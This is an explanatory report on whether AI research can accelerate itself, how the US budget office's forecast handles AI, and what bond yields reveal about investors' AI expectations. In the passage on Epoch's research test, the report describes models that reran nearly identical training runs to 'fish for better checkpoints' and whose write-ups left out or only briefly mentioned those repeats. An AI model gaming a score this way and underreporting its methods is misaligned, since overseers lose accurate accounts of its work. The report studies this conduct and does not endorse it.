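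| Total elasticity | Growth rate as algorithms improve | Result with outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls | Progress fizzles out |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Rises | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, which is why steady progress has required ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms that leave out AI's own contribution have found the same. Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore depends mainly on how much more research each better model makes possible.

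### Is one point worth 15%?

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition using rough estimates, measuring capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The test for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency. Epoch's data on computing power and test scores suggest that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must make research at least three times as productive. If each point contributes equally, that requires a continuously compounded gain of about 15% per point.

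The actual gain per point seems lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made software engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

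These numbers fall short of the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on how much the next point will add. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of those 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Lifland and colleagues also conclude that recent points must have added more than earlier ones.

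The 15% is as uncertain as the 9%. Some estimates put growth in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold a year. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the requirement changes if the other figures stay the same.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
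|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | about 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | about 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | about 23% |

With tenfold efficiency growth, a 9% gain would be enough. The calculation is a reasonable way to organize the question, but the difference between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

### What could weaken the loop

Even if the total elasticity rises above one, it may not stay there. AI might take over most of the coding but still be bad at choosing which problems to work on, so human judgment would limit the pace of research. Computing power could also run short, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

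Some algorithms also help mainly when developers train larger models, so new algorithms might stop improving AI if training runs stopped growing. A lack of better data could limit progress too, although AI may be able to produce more of this data.

A shortage like this could allow a growth spurt that at first looks self-sustaining. For example, training a model might have two steps that each use half of the computation, with AI able to improve only the second. If AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, the total computation needed falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if the second step needed no computation, efficiency would only double, because the first would need as much as before.

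More capable AI earns more revenue, which could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues model this as further feedback loops, though they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. Politics can interrupt these loops. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

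Acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, which a computer can test, without getting much better at nursing or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. AI could then have passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration while official economic forecasts still seemed accurate.

### Why acceleration ruins forecasts

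When the total elasticity is above one and stays there, the growth curve can reach infinity on a particular date. A simple example is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

Here the elasticity is two, so doubling *A* makes it improve four times as fast. Starting from *A* = 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*.

Suppose two analysts agree on the equation and the starting point. One estimates that *k* is 0.10 per year and the other 0.125.

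| Years from now | *A* if *k* = 0.10 | *A* if *k* = 0.125 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 7.9 | 4.8 | 80 | 17 |

The two analysts' forecasts are similar for the first few years. By year seven, one analyst expects more than twice as much progress as the other, and by year 7.9, 17 times as much. Under ordinary exponential growth, at 10% and 12.5% a year, their forecasts for year 7.9 would be 2.1 and 2.5 times the starting level.

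More data would help only if it were very precise. Suppose the true value of *k* is 0.10, so that the curve reaches infinity in year 10. An analyst who measures *A* after two years with an error of up to 10% could put that date anywhere from year 7 to year 18. Measurements of AI are often much less precise. The upper bound of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was about twelve times the lower bound.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that when growth is exponential or faster, margins of error widen so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. They add that such growth usually levels off into an S-curve as it reaches limits, but that nobody knows where those limits lie for automated AI research.

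An official who believed the equation could still use the two analysts' forecasts for planning. Their forecasts of *A* in year 7.9 differ by a factor of 17, but their critical dates, years 8 and 10, are only two years apart. A plan to have emergency powers and trained staff ready by year six would suit both forecasts, while a budget for year eight would suit at most one. The plan would still have to allow for both analysts being wrong about *k*.

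### Has AI research crossed the threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had.

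These thresholds concern how fast AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues' condition concerns whether improvement would keep accelerating if computing power and staff stopped growing, and both are still growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That makes AI a more likely cause, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. A company that gave every researcher a much better AI assistant might double its pace even with a total elasticity of 0.9, but the gain would then fade unless something else kept growing.

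Tom Davidson also separates the two questions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks better models have added more research labor than he expected. He also takes the recent doubling as evidence against the strongest bottleneck theories, in which a shortage of computing power would have prevented such a speed-up. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

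METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the report that matters most for judging whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

METR's later finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months has a similar limitation. It shows very fast progress on mostly software tasks, while companies were also adding chips and people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, but a computer can seldom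 check the choice of a research direction.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new technique for improving a model after its initial training. The standard to match was a method recently published by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

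Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol's write-up left the repeats out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

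Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the human paper's results even though the paper was probably in their training data, so access to the right idea was evidently not enough to match those results.

This was a single task, and a harder one than the feedback loop requires. Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because AI that can't run a project alone may still double the pace of people who can. But Epoch's result suggests that human researchers remain a bottleneck, particularly if they have to check everything an AI reports. Owen and Bye say AI is far from automating AI research, but they also call recent progress "exceptionally fast". A failure in October may therefore not be a good guide to what AI can do the following spring.

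None of this shows that AI research has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but METR's findings make it more likely than it seemed in September that AI is close. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from METR, where Cotra and the threshold calculation's lead author also work, so an error in METR's methods could mislead many people at once.

AI companies have the data that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much computation they use to train each model, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor, and how much research improves with each new model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI labor. They also propose a cheap survey of research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve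 almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips probably won't soon stop the acceleration.

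## The US budget office's first forecast with AI in it

In February 2026, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included an estimate of AI's effect for the first time in the ten-year forecast that the US Congress uses to make tax and spending decisions. The CBO assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

### How productivity reaches the budget

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) baseline projects the economy and the federal budget for the current year and the next ten, assuming current law generally stays in place. Congress uses it to judge new laws, because a bill's estimated cost is how much it would change deficits relative to the baseline. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and calls its economic projections "highly uncertain".

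CBO's long-run growth forecast has two main parts, the labor force and output per worker. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel (2026), told a Senate subcommittee that from 2031 to 2036 the potential labor force would grow by 0.4% a year and output per worker by 1.4%, for a total of 1.8%.

Output per worker rises when firms invest in more equipment or when total factor productivity rises. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adjusts its forecast of total factor productivity for separate influences, which now include AI. After a surge in immigration, for example, it allowed for a slow rise in innovation from the extra scientists and engineers (CBO 2025). Faster productivity growth raises incomes and therefore tax revenue, but it also raises interest rates,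 so the government pays more on its debt.

In its February outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that the deficit would grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and federal debt from 101% of GDP to 120%. It projected that GDP growth would average 1.8% a year from 2027. CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). This gain mostly offsets the slower labor force growth caused by lower immigration and an aging population, and the projections for later years are about the same as those of January 2025.

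CBO has explained little of how it arrived at 0.1. In December 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, a CBO report, called the direction, size and timing of AI's budget effects uncertain. Swagel's testimony attributes the faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI, but a senator could not tell from it which new evidence ought to change the number. CBO has also not published its AI assumption for the years after 2036, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

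### What a small error costs

CBO publishes estimates of how the budget would change if its economic forecast were slightly wrong. A lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The government would therefore borrow about $300 billion more than CBO expects if AI adds nothing to productivity growth, and about $300 billion less if it adds 0.2 points.

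Most of this cost comes in the later years. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower than forecast from 2027 on, GDP is 0.1% smaller in 2027, and the government loses roughly $6 billion in revenue that year. By 2036, GDP is 1% smaller and the annual loss is about $83 billion. The lost revenue totals about $400 billion over the ten years. CBO's estimate is lower, probably because slower growth also reduces interest rates.

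*How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) projects a total deficit of $24.4 trillion for 2027 to 2036, so an error of $300 billion is about 1.2% of the total. The 2025 tax and spending law added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, almost 16 times the size of that error.

### Why the test says little about a break

This kind of sensitivity test changes one number slightly and lets everything else respond as usual. Extending the rule to large changes gives strange results. If each extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth reduces the deficit by $300 billion, productivity would have to grow about 8 points faster every year to eliminate the $24.4 trillion deficit. The economy would then grow by about 10% a year and by 2036 would be more than twice the size CBO projects. CBO assumes that interest rates rise roughly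 as much as productivity growth, so the government would pay about 12% on new ten-year debt. In such an economy, wages might make up a much smaller share of income, and Congress would very likely change its tax laws.

CBO also gives ranges. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. There is about a one-third chance that growth will fall outside that range, but the range doesn't show by how much.

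Unlikely extremes also have almost no effect on a forecast from the middle of the range. If there were an 85% chance of 1.8% growth and a 15% chance of 20% growth, the rate Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive, the middle forecast would still be 1.8%, although the probability-weighted average would be about 4.5%. CBO's baseline could therefore be a good middle forecast and still a poor guide to how much Congress should prepare for a singularity-like transition.

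Acceleration could also begin within the normal range. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2027, as CBO assumes, and its contribution then doubles every year.

| Year | AI's contribution to growth (points) | Excess over the baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2029 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2031 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2033 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

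CBO's range for a single year extends 1.7 percentage points above and below its central forecast. In this example, growth would stay within a range that wide through 2031, and a recession or a tax cut could explain its difference from the forecast as well as AI could. Growth would leave the range in 2032, but AI's contribution might double again before economists agreed on the cause.

### Scenarios in place of a trend

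Dynan and two colleagues describe four scenarios instead of choosing one number. They decline to give probabilities, and they estimate what would happen to federal debt if Congress did not respond. One of the colleagues, Douglas Elmendorf, ran CBO from 2009 to 2015. All four scenarios start from CBO's long-term projection, in which debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056, and add productivity growth beyond the 0.1 points that CBO already includes.

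| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in workers | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | Top fifth | None | 126% |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | Top fifth | 2% | 126% |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Capital owners in the top fifth | 6% | 126% |

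Debt is lower when the gains are unequal because richer people pay higher tax rates. But the fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second and no less debt, because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of this income, compared with 25.9% of the top fifth's income overall. If the top fifth received the same gains partly as wages, debt would fall to about 81% of GDP, lower than it is today. The difference is an estimate of how much the shift from labor to capital that worries Korinek and Lockwood would add to the debt. The 15% is a rough figure that assumes half the income comes from new investments taxed at 10% and half from older assets and unusually high profits taxed at 28%, with a deduction for tax evasion.

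Even the broad gains may not reduce debt as much as the table suggests. In the first scenario, 30 points of the 39-point improvement come from government spending falling relative to GDP. Once people retire, their Social Security pensions rise with prices, so in a boom they fall behind wages. CBO also assumes that spending on areas such as defense and education rises only with inflation for the first ten years. But for decades Congress has kept most spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear, which is why Dynan and colleagues say it may be "partly illusory". A forecast that assumes current law becomes less realistic as growth speeds up, because faster growth gives Congress more reasons to change the law.

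In the Brookings Institution working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) instead model the budget over ten years. They compare an ordinary productivity boom with one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. A once-in-a-generation boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%, but other effects could together cancel more than half of that gain. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, income might shift to capital, and displaced workers might need support. Interest rates could also rise, and an AI arms race could increase defense spending.

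The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar proportion using a different method, which started from a survey of AI experts and economists. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, report that in the Budget Lab's middle scenario AI reduces the 2035 deficit by 1.6% of GDP, but by only 0.8% after counting the effects of workers leaving the labor force and public spending on people who lose their jobs.

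These scenarios are more useful than a sensitivity test because they let several things change at once. But Harris and colleagues found that the growth rate matters far more than any other variable, and nobody knows what it will be. None of the four scenarios from Dynan and colleagues is a singularity-like transition. In the most extreme, GDP after thirty years is 35% higher than it would otherwise have been, which means about one extra percentage point of growth a year. Added to CBO's 1.8%, that would bring annual growth to less than 3%.

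### Too cautious, or too hopeful?

Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he would include a bigger boost from AI than CBO did if he were writing the forecast now, though he added, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. CBO finalized its economic forecast on December 3, 2025, so it could not account for the faster AI progress that METR measured in 2026.

The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, 1.2 points more than CBO does, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (AEI, 2026). By CBO's rule, that gap would be worth about $3.6 trillion over ten years if productivity accounted for all of it. In May the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett forecast 5% growth for 2027. According to *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026), GDP by August was following the average forecast from a Wall Street Journal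 survey of economists. This is weak evidence about 2027, but so far it doesn't support the higher forecast.

Optimists can cite Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, which reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". On this theory, productivity follows a J-shaped curve because firms first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology and only later see the gains.

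CSIS argues that CBO is counting on productivity gains that do not exist yet. US output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022. CSIS attributes the increase mainly to firms that kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let their workforces shrink or grow more slowly. Output kept growing at about its old pace while working hours grew much less, so output per hour grew faster without any new technology. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

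CSIS tested this explanation by comparing industries. It used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one that drew on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted in which industries growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, but the measure of surplus workers did. A Federal Reserve index that removes the effect of working people and machines harder also grew only 0.07% in the year to March 2026.

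This is good evidence that AI did not cause the productivity gains up to 2024, where the industry data end, but weaker evidence against CBO's assumption, which covers the next ten years. CSIS also estimates that the forecasting error could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing if the whole labor-driven gain proved temporary. By CBO's rule, that requires an error of about 0.7 percentage points a year, seven times what CBO attributes to AI. CBO projects that output per worker will grow by 1.6% a year until 2030, up from 1.3% between 2008 and 2025. Subtracting 0.7 points would leave growth at 0.9%, so a return to the earlier average would not be enough to add $2.2 trillion. The risk from CBO's AI assumption alone is closer to $300 billion.

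The two criticisms are compatible. AI may have contributed little to productivity so far but could still contribute much more than 0.1 points a year by 2036.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board take roughly this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (November 2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that AI had small and mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They thought the recent productivity gains probably reflected factors that predate generative AI. Adoption was growing quickly, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The clearest effects were on investment and prices. Data center construction had made memory chips and other parts more expensive, enough to raise headline inflation. The economists still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

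Most of the paper's analysis was completed in June, five months before publication. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November, the length of software tasks AI can complete would have grown about 2.6-fold in those five months. The economic effects probably changed much less, but the paper still mostly described the economy as it was in the spring.

### How late figures lengthen response time

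Economic statistics are slow to show a change in trend partly because one year of growth reveals little about it. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the start of a long period of high growth is usually obvious only "with the benefit of some hindsight". If growth misses the forecast by 1.7 points in a typical year, as CBO's ranges suggest, and the misses are independent, economists would need to average about twelve years of data to reduce the error to 0.5 points, the size of the productivity gain in three of the four scenarios above. A jump of 5 points would stand out after one year. Economists could therefore detect a sudden break fairly quickly, but they might not be able to confirm a moderate change for a decade. An accelerating change might look moderate until shortly before it became extreme.

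The pandemic made the productivity trend harder to see. Productivity rose sharply and then fell back, and Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks most of this movement was a measurement problem caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. Estimates of recent growth therefore depend heavily on the starting year.

Revisions can also change the figures for past years. On the day CBO published its outlook, the Associated Press reported that the United States had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, not the half a million estimated earlier.

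The forecasting calendar adds more delay. CBO published the outlook ten weeks after finalizing the economic forecast. It usually produces two baselines a year, but according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), it produced only one in 2025, in January. Congress therefore went about 13 months without a new one. The administration's mid-year forecast was due on July 15, 2026, and Chinn was still waiting for it on August 22.

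If AI caused a jump in growth in January 2027 and CBO kept to the same calendar, the first baseline to use most of that year's data would appear in February 2028. Only then would Congress begin to debate a response. A payment that starts automatically when an official statistic crosses a set line would avoid the delay of a vote, but it still couldn't start until the statistic was published.

CSIS recommends better data as a low-cost precaution and points to the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on its effects on workers. The bill would help show where AI is changing jobs, which can be missed in total employment figures. It would do less to help the government respond quickly, because at METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold between yearly reports.

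## What government bond prices say about expected AI change

Official growth figures arrive months late, but government bond prices change every trading day, and investors who misjudge the future lose money. If a singularity-like transition were coming, investors might trade on it long before it appeared in any statistic, and a finance ministry could infer their expectations from bond prices for free.

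A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it now and keeps it until the government repays it. The yield falls when the bond's price rises. The United States also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

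In a forum post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that transformative AI would discourage saving whether it went well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and none if they expect to be dead. Less saving leaves less money to lend, which raises interest rates, so long-term real rates should be high if investors expect either outcome.

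The argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected annual growth in consumption. *ρ* is time preference, the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. *σ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and in simple models it also measures their aversion to risk.

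Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1. The real rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%, the growth rate Chow and colleagues treat as an AI-driven explosion. A 2% annual risk of extinction would raise *ρ*, and therefore the real rate, by about two points. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had exceeded 5%.

Investors would not be certain about any of this, so the post also uses probabilities. It assumes that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

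| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very low odds to transformative AI within ten years. The last two rows would indeed be hard to miss, but the first two might not stand out, because the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone. That rise probably had more to do with inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks than with AI.

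Past data give some support to the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, adds growth and inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds that real rates are higher where forecasters expect more growth. But these data cover only a few decades and include nothing close to 30% growth.

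The paper also shows how the prediction could fail. When growth is uncertain, people save more in case things go badly, and the formula gains a term for the variance of growth, *V*:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg* − ½*σ*²*V*

If *ρ* is again 1% but *σ* is 2, steady growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5%. Now suppose people come to expect average growth of 5%, with a standard deviation of 20 points because AI might enrich or ruin them. The growth term rises to 10%, the uncertainty term subtracts 8%, and the real rate falls to 3% even though expected growth has more than doubled.

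### Thirty model releases

Researchers can study whether interest rates move when investors learn something new about AI, rather than whether rates are high. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) takes this approach. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

On average, Treasury yields fell around these release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. The Ramsey rule predicts that good news about growth would raise yields instead.

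Andrews and Farboodi classified the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the releases where the forecast moved earlier, but showed no clear change around those where it moved later.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so the economists needed to know how often declines this large would occur by chance. They used three tests:

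- They picked random trading days in place of the release dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated this 5,000 times.
- They kept the release dates but shifted the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's.
- They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then checked whether the two rankings matched.

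The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value of 0.04 means that a result at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no connection with yields and the test's other assumptions held.

| Test | 15 trading days on each side | 30 trading days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
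| Faster-progress releases, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster-progress releases, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Matching the rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence that yields fall over the shorter period is fairly strong, but the evidence that they stay down for six weeks is much weaker. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025. Because each release period includes 30 trading days on either side of the release, an average trading day that year fell within more than three periods, which leaves few days outside these periods for comparison.

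The result did survive several other checks. A single event, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before the release of GPT-4, might have driven the average, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. The declines around faster-progress releases remained, though they were no longer statistically significant when some sets were left out. At long maturities, the declines were also unusually large compared with changes around randomly drawn sets of other important dates, such as central bank meetings and inflation reports.

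In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used only the three days around each of 26 AI releases because they worried that other news could easily affect yields over several weeks. They still found declines. Their averages imply that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about one percentage point in total over those 75 days, while it rose by more than three points over the other 1,356 trading days since January 2020. So even if AI news does lower yields, something else has raised them by much more, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not identify it. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the increase in their estimates of the long-run real rate.

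### The opposite result for open models

Almost all the models in these studies were closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, whose weights anyone can download, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. It covers 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. With both groups combined, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the groups was more robust than the increase around open releases, which was indistinguishable from the general trend in some checks.

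Investors may think open models will spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, and either would push rates up. They may also consider open models more dangerous, which would also raise rates under the Ramsey rule. Björkegren could not tell these explanations apart, and he acknowledges that release dates may coincide with other events that affect bond prices.

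His results also weaken the case that yields respond to the speed of AI progress. In his larger sample, yield changes did not differ meaningfully by whether Metaculus forecasters shifted their forecasts for general AI earlier or later, or by how near a model was to the frontier. Among closed models alone, the estimates leaned in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's but were extremely imprecise. A ministry that watched yields only around the best-known American releases could therefore misjudge what investors think about AI as a whole.

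### Why would good news for AI lower yields?

Taken literally, the simplest economic model implies that each of the 30 releases reduced expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Together they would have reduced it by about 1.5 points, which is most of the 1.8% growth that the Congressional Budget Office projects for the US economy. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the annual probability investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. It is hard to believe that better AI models made investors so much more pessimistic about growth or so much less likely to expect an extreme outcome.

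A change in the odds of extinction or limitless abundance can't fully explain the changes in bond prices around the releases. Either outcome would make every bond worthless, whether or not it was protected against inflation, so a change in those odds alone would leave the relative prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds unchanged. But at longer maturities, these relative prices shifted around the releases.

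Another possibility is that investors expect AI's gains to be very unequal. Suppose the owners of AI companies hold mostly shares, while the people who buy safe bonds live mainly on wages. If AI threatens those wages, bond buyers will save more and accept lower yields even as economic growth speeds up. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which he summarizes in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Wealthy people also tend to save a larger share of their income, so gains that go mostly to them could lower rates even without a threat to wages.

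Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that rich investors have more influence on prices, so rates would still rise if only an elite expected to become extremely wealthy, and that growth of 30% would be impossible without benefits across the economy. The first reply is weaker if the rich put their money into shares and leave safe bonds to others, as they do in Maresca's model.

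Faster growth could also make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) point out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth, as much as the CBO attributes to AI, would increase the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their data, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days around an average release. By their estimate, a rise of only about 0.01 points in expected growth would produce a fall of that size, which is far easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth.

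This explanation has problems too. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same article the implied fall in yields is about one percentage point instead of 0.7. It also depends on Congress saving the extra revenue, although Congress cut taxes soon after the surpluses of the late 1990s. And if the debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in those prices.

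Christensen and Rudebusch help show how much of the decline each kind of explanation could account for. They estimate the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate investors expect once any boom or slump has passed, excluding the extra return they demand for risk. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the AI releases, while the most comparable real yield fell by about 0.63 points by their averages. A lower natural rate would account for roughly 35% to 55% of the decline. Most of the rest would come from a drop in the extra return for risk, which is where safer debt would show up. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that neither explanation is enough alone.

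Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest because firms will want to invest more and households will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which could allow lower rates. Investors try to predict what the Fed will do, so bond yields partly reflect their guesses about Warsh's view of AI.

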